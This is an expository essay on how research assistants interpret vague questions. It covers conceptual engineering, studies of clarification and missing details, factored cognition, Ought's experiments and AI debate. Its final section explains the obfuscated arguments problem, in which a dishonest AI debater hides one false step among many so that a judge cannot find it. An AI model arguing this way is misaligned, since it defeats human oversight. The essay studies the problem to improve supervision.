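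Pinder notes that this defence works only if the old concept stays in use beside the new one. That is probably the most useful point in the exchange for anyone designing an assistant. If a report explains why low recorded crime suggests that the walk to work is safe, the baker can dispute the reasons, whereas a crime rate alone under the heading "Safety" leaves her only the number to dispute.

### When a revised concept keeps the topic

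Philosophers now call the deliberate improvement of concepts *conceptual engineering*, and they still argue about whether it changes the subject. Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, says this depends on the question under discussion. A child filling in a worksheet asks "What is a planet?" to learn about the things people currently call planets. In 2006, when the International Astronomical Union was debating a new definition, an astronomer could have asked the same question to start a discussion of what the word should cover. A new definition answers the astronomer's question but not the child's. Similarly, a council designing a grant scheme might ask which neighbourhoods are safe in order to settle a definition of "safe", while the baker wants to know about the neighbourhood.

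Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, thinks the wider dispute has stalled because "subject" has a loose sense and a strict one. If two people disagree about whether same-sex couples can marry, they are both talking about marriage in the loose sense, but about different things in the strict sense. Defenders of conceptual engineering rely on the loose sense and critics on the strict one, and Belleri sees no general reason to prefer either.

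McPherson and Plunkett (2021) argue in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* that what kind of continuity people need, and how much, depends on their interests. For example, they may want to avoid misunderstandings, or to still be able to discuss what mattered when they used the old concept. Philosophers can disagree indefinitely about whose interests should count, but an assistant has an easier job because it works for a particular asker.

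*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) presents a stronger version of Strawson's worry, that the original problem can remain unsolved even if the subject hasn't changed. A crime rate, for example, is loosely about safety, but the baker may still not know whether to take the flat after reading it.

### Testing the crime rate

Suppose the assistant replaces the baker's question with "Does the neighbourhood have fewer than 60 recorded crimes a year per 1,000 residents?" Here are two neighbourhoods, invented for this example, that she already knows well.

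| | Station Quarter | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Recorded crimes a year | 300 | 240 |
| Recorded crimes per 1,000 residents | 150 | 40 |
| What happens there | Shoplifting and thefts from daytime visitors; quiet at night | Robberies before dawn, often unreported; most people stay indoors |
| The baker's judgment | clearly safe | clearly unsafe |

The cutoff gets both neighbourhoods wrong. Station Quarter has a high rate partly because visitors count as victims but not as residents. Hillside has a low one partly because people are too frightened to go out and get robbed. A different cutoff wouldn't help. Let $S$ be the places she considers clearly safe, $U$ the places she considers clearly unsafe, and $m$ a measure on which higher numbers are supposed to mean more danger. Some cutoff respects all her clear cases only if

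$$\max_{x \in S} m(x) < \min_{y \in U} m(y).$$

Here the left side is at least 150 and the right side is at most 40. The assistant has chosen the wrong measure, and being more careful about the number 60 will not fix that.

So Strawson's objection applies to the baker. If she is puzzled that Hillside has low crime figures and yet feels dangerous, she can't use the figures to decide whether to trust them or her fear. Carnap's reply better fits an analyst who has to compare 200 neighbourhoods and decide where to send police officers. The analyst needs an exact, simple measure, and thefts from visitors matter for that decision. The analyst might reasonably accept the crime rate as a tool, with a warning about unreported crime.

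Trying to calculate a rate can also help the baker, in the way Maher described. Somebody has to decide which crimes to count, at what hours and against whom. Those choices lead to a better question: how many robberies and assaults happen between three and five in the morning on the streets between the flat and the bakery, for every 1,000 people who walk there? The city may not have that figure, but the baker would at least know what information she lacked.

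### Askers who find out what they mean by seeing answers

Unlike the baker, who had clear cases in mind from the beginning, some people discover what they want only when they see some answers. The best-known evidence comes from a study of developers who use one language model to grade the outputs of another. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) asked nine industry practitioners to set up automatic grading with a tool called EvalGen. The standard task was to check how well a model picked out named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the practitioners could edit. They then marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the automatic tests that best matched their marks.

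The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. The study calls this *criteria drift*. Some people added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Some reinterpreted the criteria they had. For example, two people at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

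Seeing outputs also revealed that participants meant different things by the same criterion. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all. Another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which checked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The study was small and gave participants little time to repeat the process, so it can't establish this. It also doesn't show why the two participants changed "all" to "most". Perhaps they realized that they had never cared about every noun, or perhaps they lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. Someone who asks about crime and sees that only recorded crime is available could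 likewise decide, too conveniently, that recorded crime was what they meant.

Later work follows judgments over longer periods. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated 182 conversations with language models and rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours later. Trust was the only dimension with a statistically significant change ($p = 0.045$), and most of the changes were downwards. This is weak evidence that people's standards shift. A result so close to the usual threshold could easily be chance when a study tests several dimensions. Interviews also showed that some people revised their ratings after seeing how things turned out. Someone who cooks a recipe and dislikes the result has learned something about the recipe, but their standards may not have changed.

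If raters become stricter or more lenient over time, a system can look worse or better than it is. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses control ideas to correct for this. Its researchers tuned a system for generating research ideas to one wave of human ratings, then tested whether the system's later ideas still did better after adjusting for changes in how people rated the controls.

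*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) concludes that tools that require people to state all their criteria in advance miss the ones people discover as they go. Its scoring tool, Attune, looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from outputs with other scores. A research assistant could use the same idea by describing five neighbourhoods to the baker and asking which she would walk through at four in the morning.

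### Knowing revision and silent change

If askers can legitimately change their minds, a faithful investigation can end with a different question from the one it began with. The baker might look at a map of robberies, decide that she won't walk to work wherever she lives, and ask whether the flat is near a night bus. An answer about the bus is then faithful to what she wants to know. If the assistant had switched questions without telling her, that would be meaning drift, even if the sub-questions and evidence were identical.

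As with endorsement, the change is made knowingly only if the baker understands what the new question leaves out. A single counterexample, "By this measure, Hillside counts as safe", would probably lead her to reject the crime rate as a measure of safety.

Askers can also shift what they mean without noticing. After reading many pages of crime rates, the baker may start to treat the rate as what she meant all along. She can check for this by going back to her first clear cases. If she still thinks Hillside is unsafe, she hasn't accepted the new measure. If she now thinks it is safe and can explain why, she may have changed her mind.

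An assistant can cause meaning drift even by sticking to the agreed plan. If early findings would have led the baker to revise her question, but she sees nothing until the final report, the agent may spend an hour on sub-questions she would have dropped. One practitioner in the EvalGen study, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first. A research agent could similarly show the asker a few findings before it settles the rest of the plan.

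## How assistants fill in what the asker left out

An assistant can show early findings only if the asker is still there to read them. Often it has just one line of text and must fill in whatever the asker left out. If the baker types "Is this neighbourhood safe?" without mentioning the flat, the bakery or the hour, the assistant may take her for a tourist and plan sub-questions about pickpockets and evening transport. Those sub-questions might fully cover a tourist's question, but the assistant would have changed the meaning of hers before writing any of them.

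### How people and models read an unclear question

Srikanth and colleagues studied how people answering questions on the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions interpret them. In one exchange, someone asks why the TI-84, a school calculator, is still "so huge" when a phone can do so much more. The answerer takes "huge" to mean popular and explains that teachers want the whole class to use the same tool. The asker replies that they meant bulky.

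The researchers collected 500 exchanges like this one, each with a question, an answer and the asker's reply. They chose 400 of them because the reply seemed to show an unmet need, so the collection doesn't show how common misreadings are. One group of linguists saw only the question and answer, and wrote down the question the answerer seemed to be answering. A second group also saw the reply, and rewrote the question to match what the asker had meant.

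To compare people with models, the researchers had two language models list possible readings of each question. Merging near-duplicates left about nine readings per question. Another model then judged which readings each comment in the Reddit thread addressed. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if comment $j$ addresses reading $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u_j$ be the comment's upvotes. Then

$$s_i = \sum_j u_j M_{ij}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

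Here $s_i$ is the support for reading $i$, and $p_i$ is its share of the distribution. The entropy $H$ is low if one reading dominates and high if support is spread over many, which marks the question as poorly posed. The measure is rough, since the exponentials can give a reading with a small lead in votes nearly all of the distribution. As a check, two people rated the readings of the 50 lowest-entropy and 50 highest-entropy questions without seeing the threads, and their ratings were also more spread out for the high-entropy questions.

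Twelve models then answered the same questions in at most five sentences each. On average, a person's answer addressed 44% of the possible readings and a model's answer addressed 77%. People tended to pick one reading and work out with the asker whether it was right. When someone asked whether a siren's tone depends on the vehicle's speed, one answerer asked whether they meant the change in pitch as it approaches, and explained the Doppler effect in case they did. The asker wanted to know how different sounds get triggered, and was able to correct the guess in two sentences.

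The models addressed most of the readings but often gave most weight to the wrong ones. When people agreed on a reading, models tended to favour a different one or divide their answers among several. For "Why can't I get drunk?", people mostly addressed whether the asker was drinking in a way that doesn't lead to intoxication, while models discussed the legal drinking age and interactions with medicines.

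The 77% may also overstate the models' performance, because language models wrote the list of readings, and GPT-4o both helped write it and was one of the twelve models tested. When a team of students listed their own readings of 30 questions, 22% of those readings were missing from the models' list. A chatbot can mention nine readings in a paragraph, but a deep research agent usually has to choose among them, because investigating all nine would take roughly nine times the work.

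### Research agents with details missing

Wen and colleagues measured what happens when research agents make that choice. They first had three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spend two weeks asking DR Tulu questions from their own work. If an answer fell short, the researcher rewrote the question and tried again until satisfied. In 176 of the resulting 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information that the first one lacked.

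Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked some of the scope, such as a period, place or population. Another gap was precise terminology, which 37% lacked, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria or a comparison. About a fifth lacked more than one kind of information. Three people are too few to represent askers in general, and the counts include only the gaps they noticed.

The team then had a model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. Three agents answered both the complete question $q$ and a reduced version $q_r$. A judge model scored both answers $a$ against the complete question, which gives the average effect of the missing details:

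$$\Delta_r = \mathbb{E}_q\big[S(a(q_r);q) - S(a(q);q)\big].$$

The table shows average scores for complete questions, followed by scores for versions with all three kinds of information removed.

| Benchmark | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.791 → 0.294 | 0.610 → 0.215 | 0.840 → 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.477 → 0.308 | 0.524 → 0.377 | 0.438 → 0.207 |
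| DeepResearch Bench | 0.457 → 0.258 | 0.391 → 0.214 | 0.431 → 0.259 |

The agents lost between about a quarter and two-thirds of their scores. Removing just one kind of information could be enough to lower scores. On ResearchQA, removing only the scope lowered DR Tulu's score from 0.791 to 0.615, and replacing technical terms with generic words lowered it to 0.565. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less. On ScholarQA-Bench, many of the drops from removing one kind of information were not statistically significant.

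Some of this loss is unavoidable. One benchmark question is about nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor who saw only the shortened question could easily have made the same guess. In other cases the missing detail didn't matter. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed both substances, and its score rose.

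Readers couldn't tell from the citations that an answer had missed the need. When the researchers removed all the details, *citation precision*, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers left out Tongyi DeepResearch because it doesn't cite its sources explicitly. The result doesn't prove that citations never get worse, but the tranexamic acid report could have sound citations throughout and still be about the wrong patients.

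In most runs on the fully reduced questions, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Depending on the benchmark, this was true of 48–87% of DR Tulu's runs, 55–74% of GPT-5.4's and 80–93% of Tongyi DeepResearch's. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13–18% of runs, and the other two did so in at most 2%. In the remaining runs, the agent stated an assumption and carried on. No user was there to answer GPT-5.4's questions, and a response that only asks a question would presumably score close to zero, so part of GPT-5.4's loss may come from runs in which it sensibly asked for clarification.

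In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more points than runs in which it didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mostly when the gap is serious, which would make those runs worse whatever the agent did. So the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Stating them probably helps in a way the scores don't measure, because an asker who reads "assuming you mean patients coughing up blood" at the top of a report knows immediately to stop and correct it.

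The agents' search terms suggest where their guesses came from. The researchers traced each word of a search query to the user's question, an earlier query, a document the agent had retrieved, or none of these. When scope or terminology was missing, a smaller share of words came from the user's question, and in most cases a larger share came from none of the three sources. The researchers attribute those untraced words to what the model learned in training. Part of the shift occurs because a shorter question has fewer words to borrow, but it is also consistent with agents filling gaps with whatever is most familiar from training. With all the details missing, the agents also jumped between facets of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

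These percentages may not apply to the strongest closed systems. The study could only use agents whose search steps were visible, which excluded the commercial research products. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models, and GPT-5.4 used another agent's tools. A commercial product might notice more of what the asker left out, or ask about it more often.

### Asking instead of guessing

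The obvious remedy for a vague question is to ask what the user meant, but the models tested in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) rarely did. The study gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, no model sought clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages mostly made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie suspect that models learn not to ask because training rewards responses that people rate as helpful.

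Research also suggests that models can detect ambiguity without acting on it. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a few of a model's neurons, sometimes only one, can separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. Manipulating their activity shifted models from answering to abstaining.

Some of these results, though, are weak evidence that the models knew a question was ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also flagged 62% of the clear ones. If it had asked for clarification every time it flagged a question, it would have done so for most of the clear ones. The models had also been told to answer directly, which did little to encourage clarifying questions.

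Newer models behave differently when they have an explicit way to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a tool for contacting the user during simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These large differences suggest that developers can change how reluctant a model is to ask.

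The benefits of asking clarifying questions are easiest to measure in programming, where tests show whether a solution works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software issues and had a model summarize each one, removing much of the detail. Another model, which could see the full issue, played the user. When coding agents were required to ask questions, every agent solved significantly more issues than it did from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had when given the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

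The agents did much worse at deciding whether to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that asking was critical to success. Llama asked about almost everything, including 93% of the issues that were already complete. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, failing to ask about 18% of the incomplete issues and asking needlessly about 3% of the complete ones.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to question the user first and then pass a fuller request to an existing deep research agent. OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 on DeepResearch Bench with no questions, 40.3 with OpenAI's own clarifying step, and 44.9 with the trained questioner. However, the simulated user's hidden wishes came partly from the rubric that later graded the report, so a good question could reveal grading criteria. On a benchmark that used profiles of real people instead, the personalization score was 5.29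 with no questions, 5.99 with OpenAI's step, and only 6.10 with the trained questioner.

### When an interruption is worth it

Clarification can also make a report worse. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let seven models ask questions before, during and after their research, up to five times in all. It scored each report on how closely it matched a target report that reflected one set of preferences. Asking questions raised the average score by 6.39 points, improving the result in 74.4% of cases and worsening it in 19.9%. It also more than doubled the estimated cost of a report from Claude Sonnet 4.5, from $0.99 to $2.22, but raised GPT-5.1's only from $0.47 to $0.59.

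The simulated user in that study could consult the target report and replied every time. A real asker may have gone to lunch. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs the asker $L$, and a question costs them $c$. If the asker can give a useful reply with probability $r$, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,r\,L > c.$$

If an assistant has an 80% chance of guessing correctly, a 90% chance of getting a useful reply if it asks, and would waste 30 minutes on a wrong report, asking saves $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 30 = 5.4$ minutes on average, well over the one minute the interruption takes. If a wrong guess wastes only 30 seconds, asking saves about five seconds, and the assistant might as well guess. So it was reasonable for the answerer on Reddit to guess about the siren, but an agent about to spend half an hour on research should usually ask.

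By the same inequality, a question is more worth asking when only the asker can answer it. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-V2 often wasted turns asking about implementation details the user didn't know. In the baker's case, the assistant can look up where robberies happen, but only she can tell it what time she leaves for work.

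An assistant may need to ask several questions. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, models rarely mistake an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they tend to underestimate how much is missing. An assistant might therefore ask one good question and start work too soon. But asking too many questions can also hurt. Luo and colleagues found that report scores improved as the number of questions rose to nine, then fell at twelve. Their users were simulated and couldn't get bored, whereas nine questions is already a lot to ask of a person who only wanted a report.

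Timing matters most when the missing information is the goal. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at fixed points in an agent's run, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks, agents solved 40% if they never learned the goal and 80% if they had it from the start. They solved 78% if they learned it 10% of the way through the run, and 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through. At 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

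The explanation they propose is that an agent can't recover work it has already done on a wrong assumption. If $C(t)$ is the share of its actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing information, then the value of learning it at that point is at most

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)).$$

All the sub-questions in a research plan depend on its purpose, so the agent should ask about purpose before it plans. It can ask later about details such as which of two crime databases to use. In the simulated office work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through a task. Some of these figures come from small groups of tasks, and none of the tasks was a research report, so the exact percentages may not apply to research reports.

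### When the asker doesn't know

If the asker can't give a useful reply, $r$ is close to zero and even a well-timed clarifying question is pointless. In one Reddit exchange from Srikanth and colleagues, somebody asks whether literature can be about something other than humans. When an answerer tries to find out what they mean, the asker suggests that the question might be whether biology textbooks can be literature, then adds, "but I'm not sure myself". People whose need is still at one of Taylor's earlier levels are often in this position.

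Asking people to write longer instructions won't solve this. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals described the same long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Participants generally thought an AI would follow instructions literally and miss their intent, so they wrote out steps, sources and points at which it had to check in. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" might set up something powerful but very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to keep it simple.

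Nobody ran these instructions, so the study shows what people believe about AI, not whether the extra words work. Extra words can only fill gaps that the writer knows about, and the junior researchers who used DR Tulu often discovered what they had left out only after a disappointing answer. The belief that AI is literal could also mislead askers, since the agents in that study readily supplied a scope that nobody had given them. Some of the professionals did expect this. They feared that an AI would pick one direction and go ahead with it, and they wanted it to clarify their intent before starting.

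Assistants can also give the asker something to react to. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoverLLM* that asking "what kind of tone do you want?" doesn't help people who don't know. They trained models to offer options while the user's wishes are unclear and to refine the work as those wishes become clearer. In writing and drawing tasks, this improved performance by over 10% and shortened conversations by up to 40%. But their simulated users had a complete set of wishes from the start, hidden until the model said something that brought them out. A real person may not have a finished preference, and may just adopt one of the options offered.

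A broad answer can help someone who asks a vague question. Srikanth and colleagues found that, among askers who gave feedback, those with poorly posed questions were more likely than others to say that an answer had met their need. Some answers raised something the asker hadn't considered. One person who asked about the resting position of the tongue learned that it can depend on a speaker's native language. The baker's AI assistant could take a minute to write a few sentences about robberies on the way to work, burglaries at the flat and traffic on unlit roads, then ask which of these worries her before it plans an hour of research.

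## Factored cognition: splitting a question into self-contained parts

Once the baker has said what worries her, her assistant can divide the research among several agents. One looks up robberies, another burglaries, and a third street lighting. Each agent may receive only its own sub-question, with no mention of the baker, the flat or four in the morning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, once hoped that dividing work this way could answer even very hard questions.

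### Why alignment researchers wanted self-contained parts

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research lab Ought, describes an attempt to solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the larger problem. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into sub-tasks that are easier than the original and self-contained. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for, so a person working on one piece of a hard physics problem wouldn't need to know that the problem was about physics.

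Ought illustrates the hope behind factored cognition with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, you and two layers of copies can do about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks would remain impossible no matter how many layers you added.

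The purpose of splitting questions this way was to help people supervise AI. Developers train a model by judging how well it does, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that some tasks, such as managing the security of a large computer network, are too big for any one person to judge. If the work consists of small steps, a person might check the steps instead of the result, and so supervise a system more capable than they are. Ought argued in a 2018 talk that any bad outcome from such a system would have to come through reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a much better starting point than training on results alone.

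### Iterated amplification, one question at a time

Christiano and colleagues proposed a training method, *iterated amplification*, that depends on this kind of splitting. Their worked example is close to the mayor's problem: which of two designs for a public transit system is better? Let $H$ be a person and $X$ the model in training. Four processes run side by side:

1. $H$ receives the question $Q$ and asks $X$ a sub-question $Q_1$, such as "Which design is more useful?" $X$ replies with $A_1$. $H$ asks about costs and risks in the same way, then writes an answer $A$ to the original question. The transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$ goes into a collection.
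2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these transcripts to predict what $H$ would ask and how $H$ would combine the replies.
3. $H'$ takes over $H$'s role and answers many more questions with $X$'s help.
4. $X$ learns to give those answers directly, without any splitting.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions, such as "Which design has the lower fare?" $X$ learns to copy these answers. $H$ can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, $X$ learns those too, and the process continues. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating a huge team of copies of $H$. The splitting disappears, and $X$ may solve the problem in a completely different way.

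Each sub-question can be split further. In the example, one part of "Which design is more useful?" is a search for particular routes or groups of users that each design serves badly. That search would probably have found the mayor's outlying estate, which didn't show up in any of the four earlier statistics.

However, the method doesn't define "better". Christiano and colleagues say that the objective is only implicit in how the person combines the answers, which usually requires value judgments as well as facts. They hope that $X$ will learn those judgments along with everything else. So if $H$ is a transport planner who cares mostly about ridership, $X$ will learn the planner's idea of a better network, and its answers to the mayor will reflect that idea instead of the mayor's. The method also requires less of sub-questions than coverage does. Their answers only have to help slightly, because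 $X$ will still do better with them than without them, and that improvement is enough to train on.

The experiments in the paper tested the training process rather than the hypothesis. They used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. The model learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per task. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

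### Whether a part can stand alone

Coverage relates the original question to the sub-questions as the planner means them. Factoring also requires the worker to understand each sub-question as the planner does. Let $q_i$ be what the planner meant and $q_i'$ the question the worker answers. Even if $q_1, \dots, q_n$ cover $Q$, $q_1', \dots, q_n'$ may not. A planner who asks "How many robberies were there on Canal Street last year?" may mean robberies of people on foot, while the worker also counts the robbery of a jeweller's shop.

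A sceptic can argue that this condition is often impossible to meet, because context is part of what a question means. People leave most of what they mean unsaid and rely on the listener to know why they are asking. The planner can write some of this context into the sub-question, but only what they already know will matter. Suppose the agent counting robberies finds a notice that the council switches off the lights on Canal Street at one in the morning. If the agent knew about the baker, it would report the notice immediately, but it has no reason to include it in a count of robberies. To be sure of getting the notice, the planner would have to describe the baker's whole situation, and then the sub-question would no longer be independent of the whole question.

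Defenders of factoring can reply that planners can pass context along with some extra work. Ought's 2018 design used *pointers*, references to large documents that a worker can open as needed, so a short question could be about a whole book. Christiano and colleagues similarly imagine $H$ splitting a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document into questions about smaller and smaller portions of it.

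In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 participants split questions and answered the parts, usually with 90 seconds for each part. The questions were mostly reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or at least six times as long. In its talk, Ought had accepted very large increases in work, reasoning that nobody would run the full tree of questions in the end because a trained model would imitate its results. A deep research agent does run every step, so it can't avoid the extra work this way.

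The reply is convincing for context that the planner can name, such as the hour of the baker's walk. It is weaker when nobody knows yet what will matter, because a worker with a pointer to the baker's full request still has to realize that the request is worth opening. A harder case, also raised in Ought's talk, is problems for which people normally build up concepts over a long time. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve the next exercise because they have done the earlier ones, and it wasn't clear how to replace that experience with many strangers working for 15 minutes each.

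### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought's *relay* experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, let people divide the work however they liked. Each programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then left notes and code for the next person. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. According to Ought's account from the time, 98 people signed up, and participants solved four of 40 puzzles in 281 ten-minute attempts, which took about 47 hours in total.

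The result of four out of 40 is weak evidence against factored cognition, because only 25 of the puzzles had at least five attempts, and five attempts add up to less than an hour of work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Ought noted that some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles under any conditions, and there was no group of solo programmers for comparison. Ben Goldhaber, who organized the relay, later said there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition, since the failures could have come from the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software.

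In one chain of 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because nobody could understand the problem and find the mistake in ten minutes. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That step is self-contained because "Is this number prime?" means the same thing whatever the answer is for, which is not true of most questions about neighbourhoods or buses.

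The relay also let every player read the original puzzle and all the notes, although the most important condition for the hypothesis is that people can't see the whole problem. Its failures therefore provide little evidence about how people perform under that condition.

### Judging arguments about film reviews

Ought later switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of an expert's work. The resulting experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell a true claim from a false one.

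An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by a few short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the case. The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw only one step of the case. Some judges saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all of them were true. Others saw quotations and estimated how likely one subclaim was to be true. A claim passed only if every step in its case passed.

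The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments. The table compares judges who saw only the claim, the claim with quotations, or the full case with subclaims. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that judges accepted.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
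| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With subclaims, the judges accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones, but Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, to get the best recall with precision above 80%. A different rule lowered the accuracy with subclaims from 69% to 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle. The results don't establish that adding subclaims was better than showing quotations alone.

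The mistakes are more useful than the averages, because several of them came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full review, then

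$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

Often no short quotation could correct the impression, because the evidence against it was spread over the whole review. In an opposite case, a review praised a film through a long account of its heroine's bad day, and no single sentence of that account gave much evidence of the film's quality.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seemed to support the false claim because they said that the film was political, that it criticized Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Under one of the rules Ought examined, judges wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of those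 cases they didn't notice that key evidence was missing. A mayor reviewing a research plan can overlook a missing sub-question in the same way.

The experiment can't show how common such mistakes would be elsewhere. The same Ought employees wrote the claims and the cases for them, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. All the source material was also about a page long, whereas a deep research agent may have to condense hundreds of pages.

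### When nobody can find the false step

Even when everyone understands every part, it may be impossible to tell which part is false. Researchers ran into this problem while testing *debate*, a method related to iterated amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. They split their arguments into smaller claims and focus on one they dispute, so the judge has to check only a small part of a long argument.

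In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. *Debate update* describes what they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where.

They show how to do this with logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". In formal logic, "if $A$, then $F$" is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. Nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether $A$ is true. The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way. After $d$ rounds there are $2^d$ steps, and only one of them is false. With ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks 100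 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

The honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. That doesn't help the judge, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, and that the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

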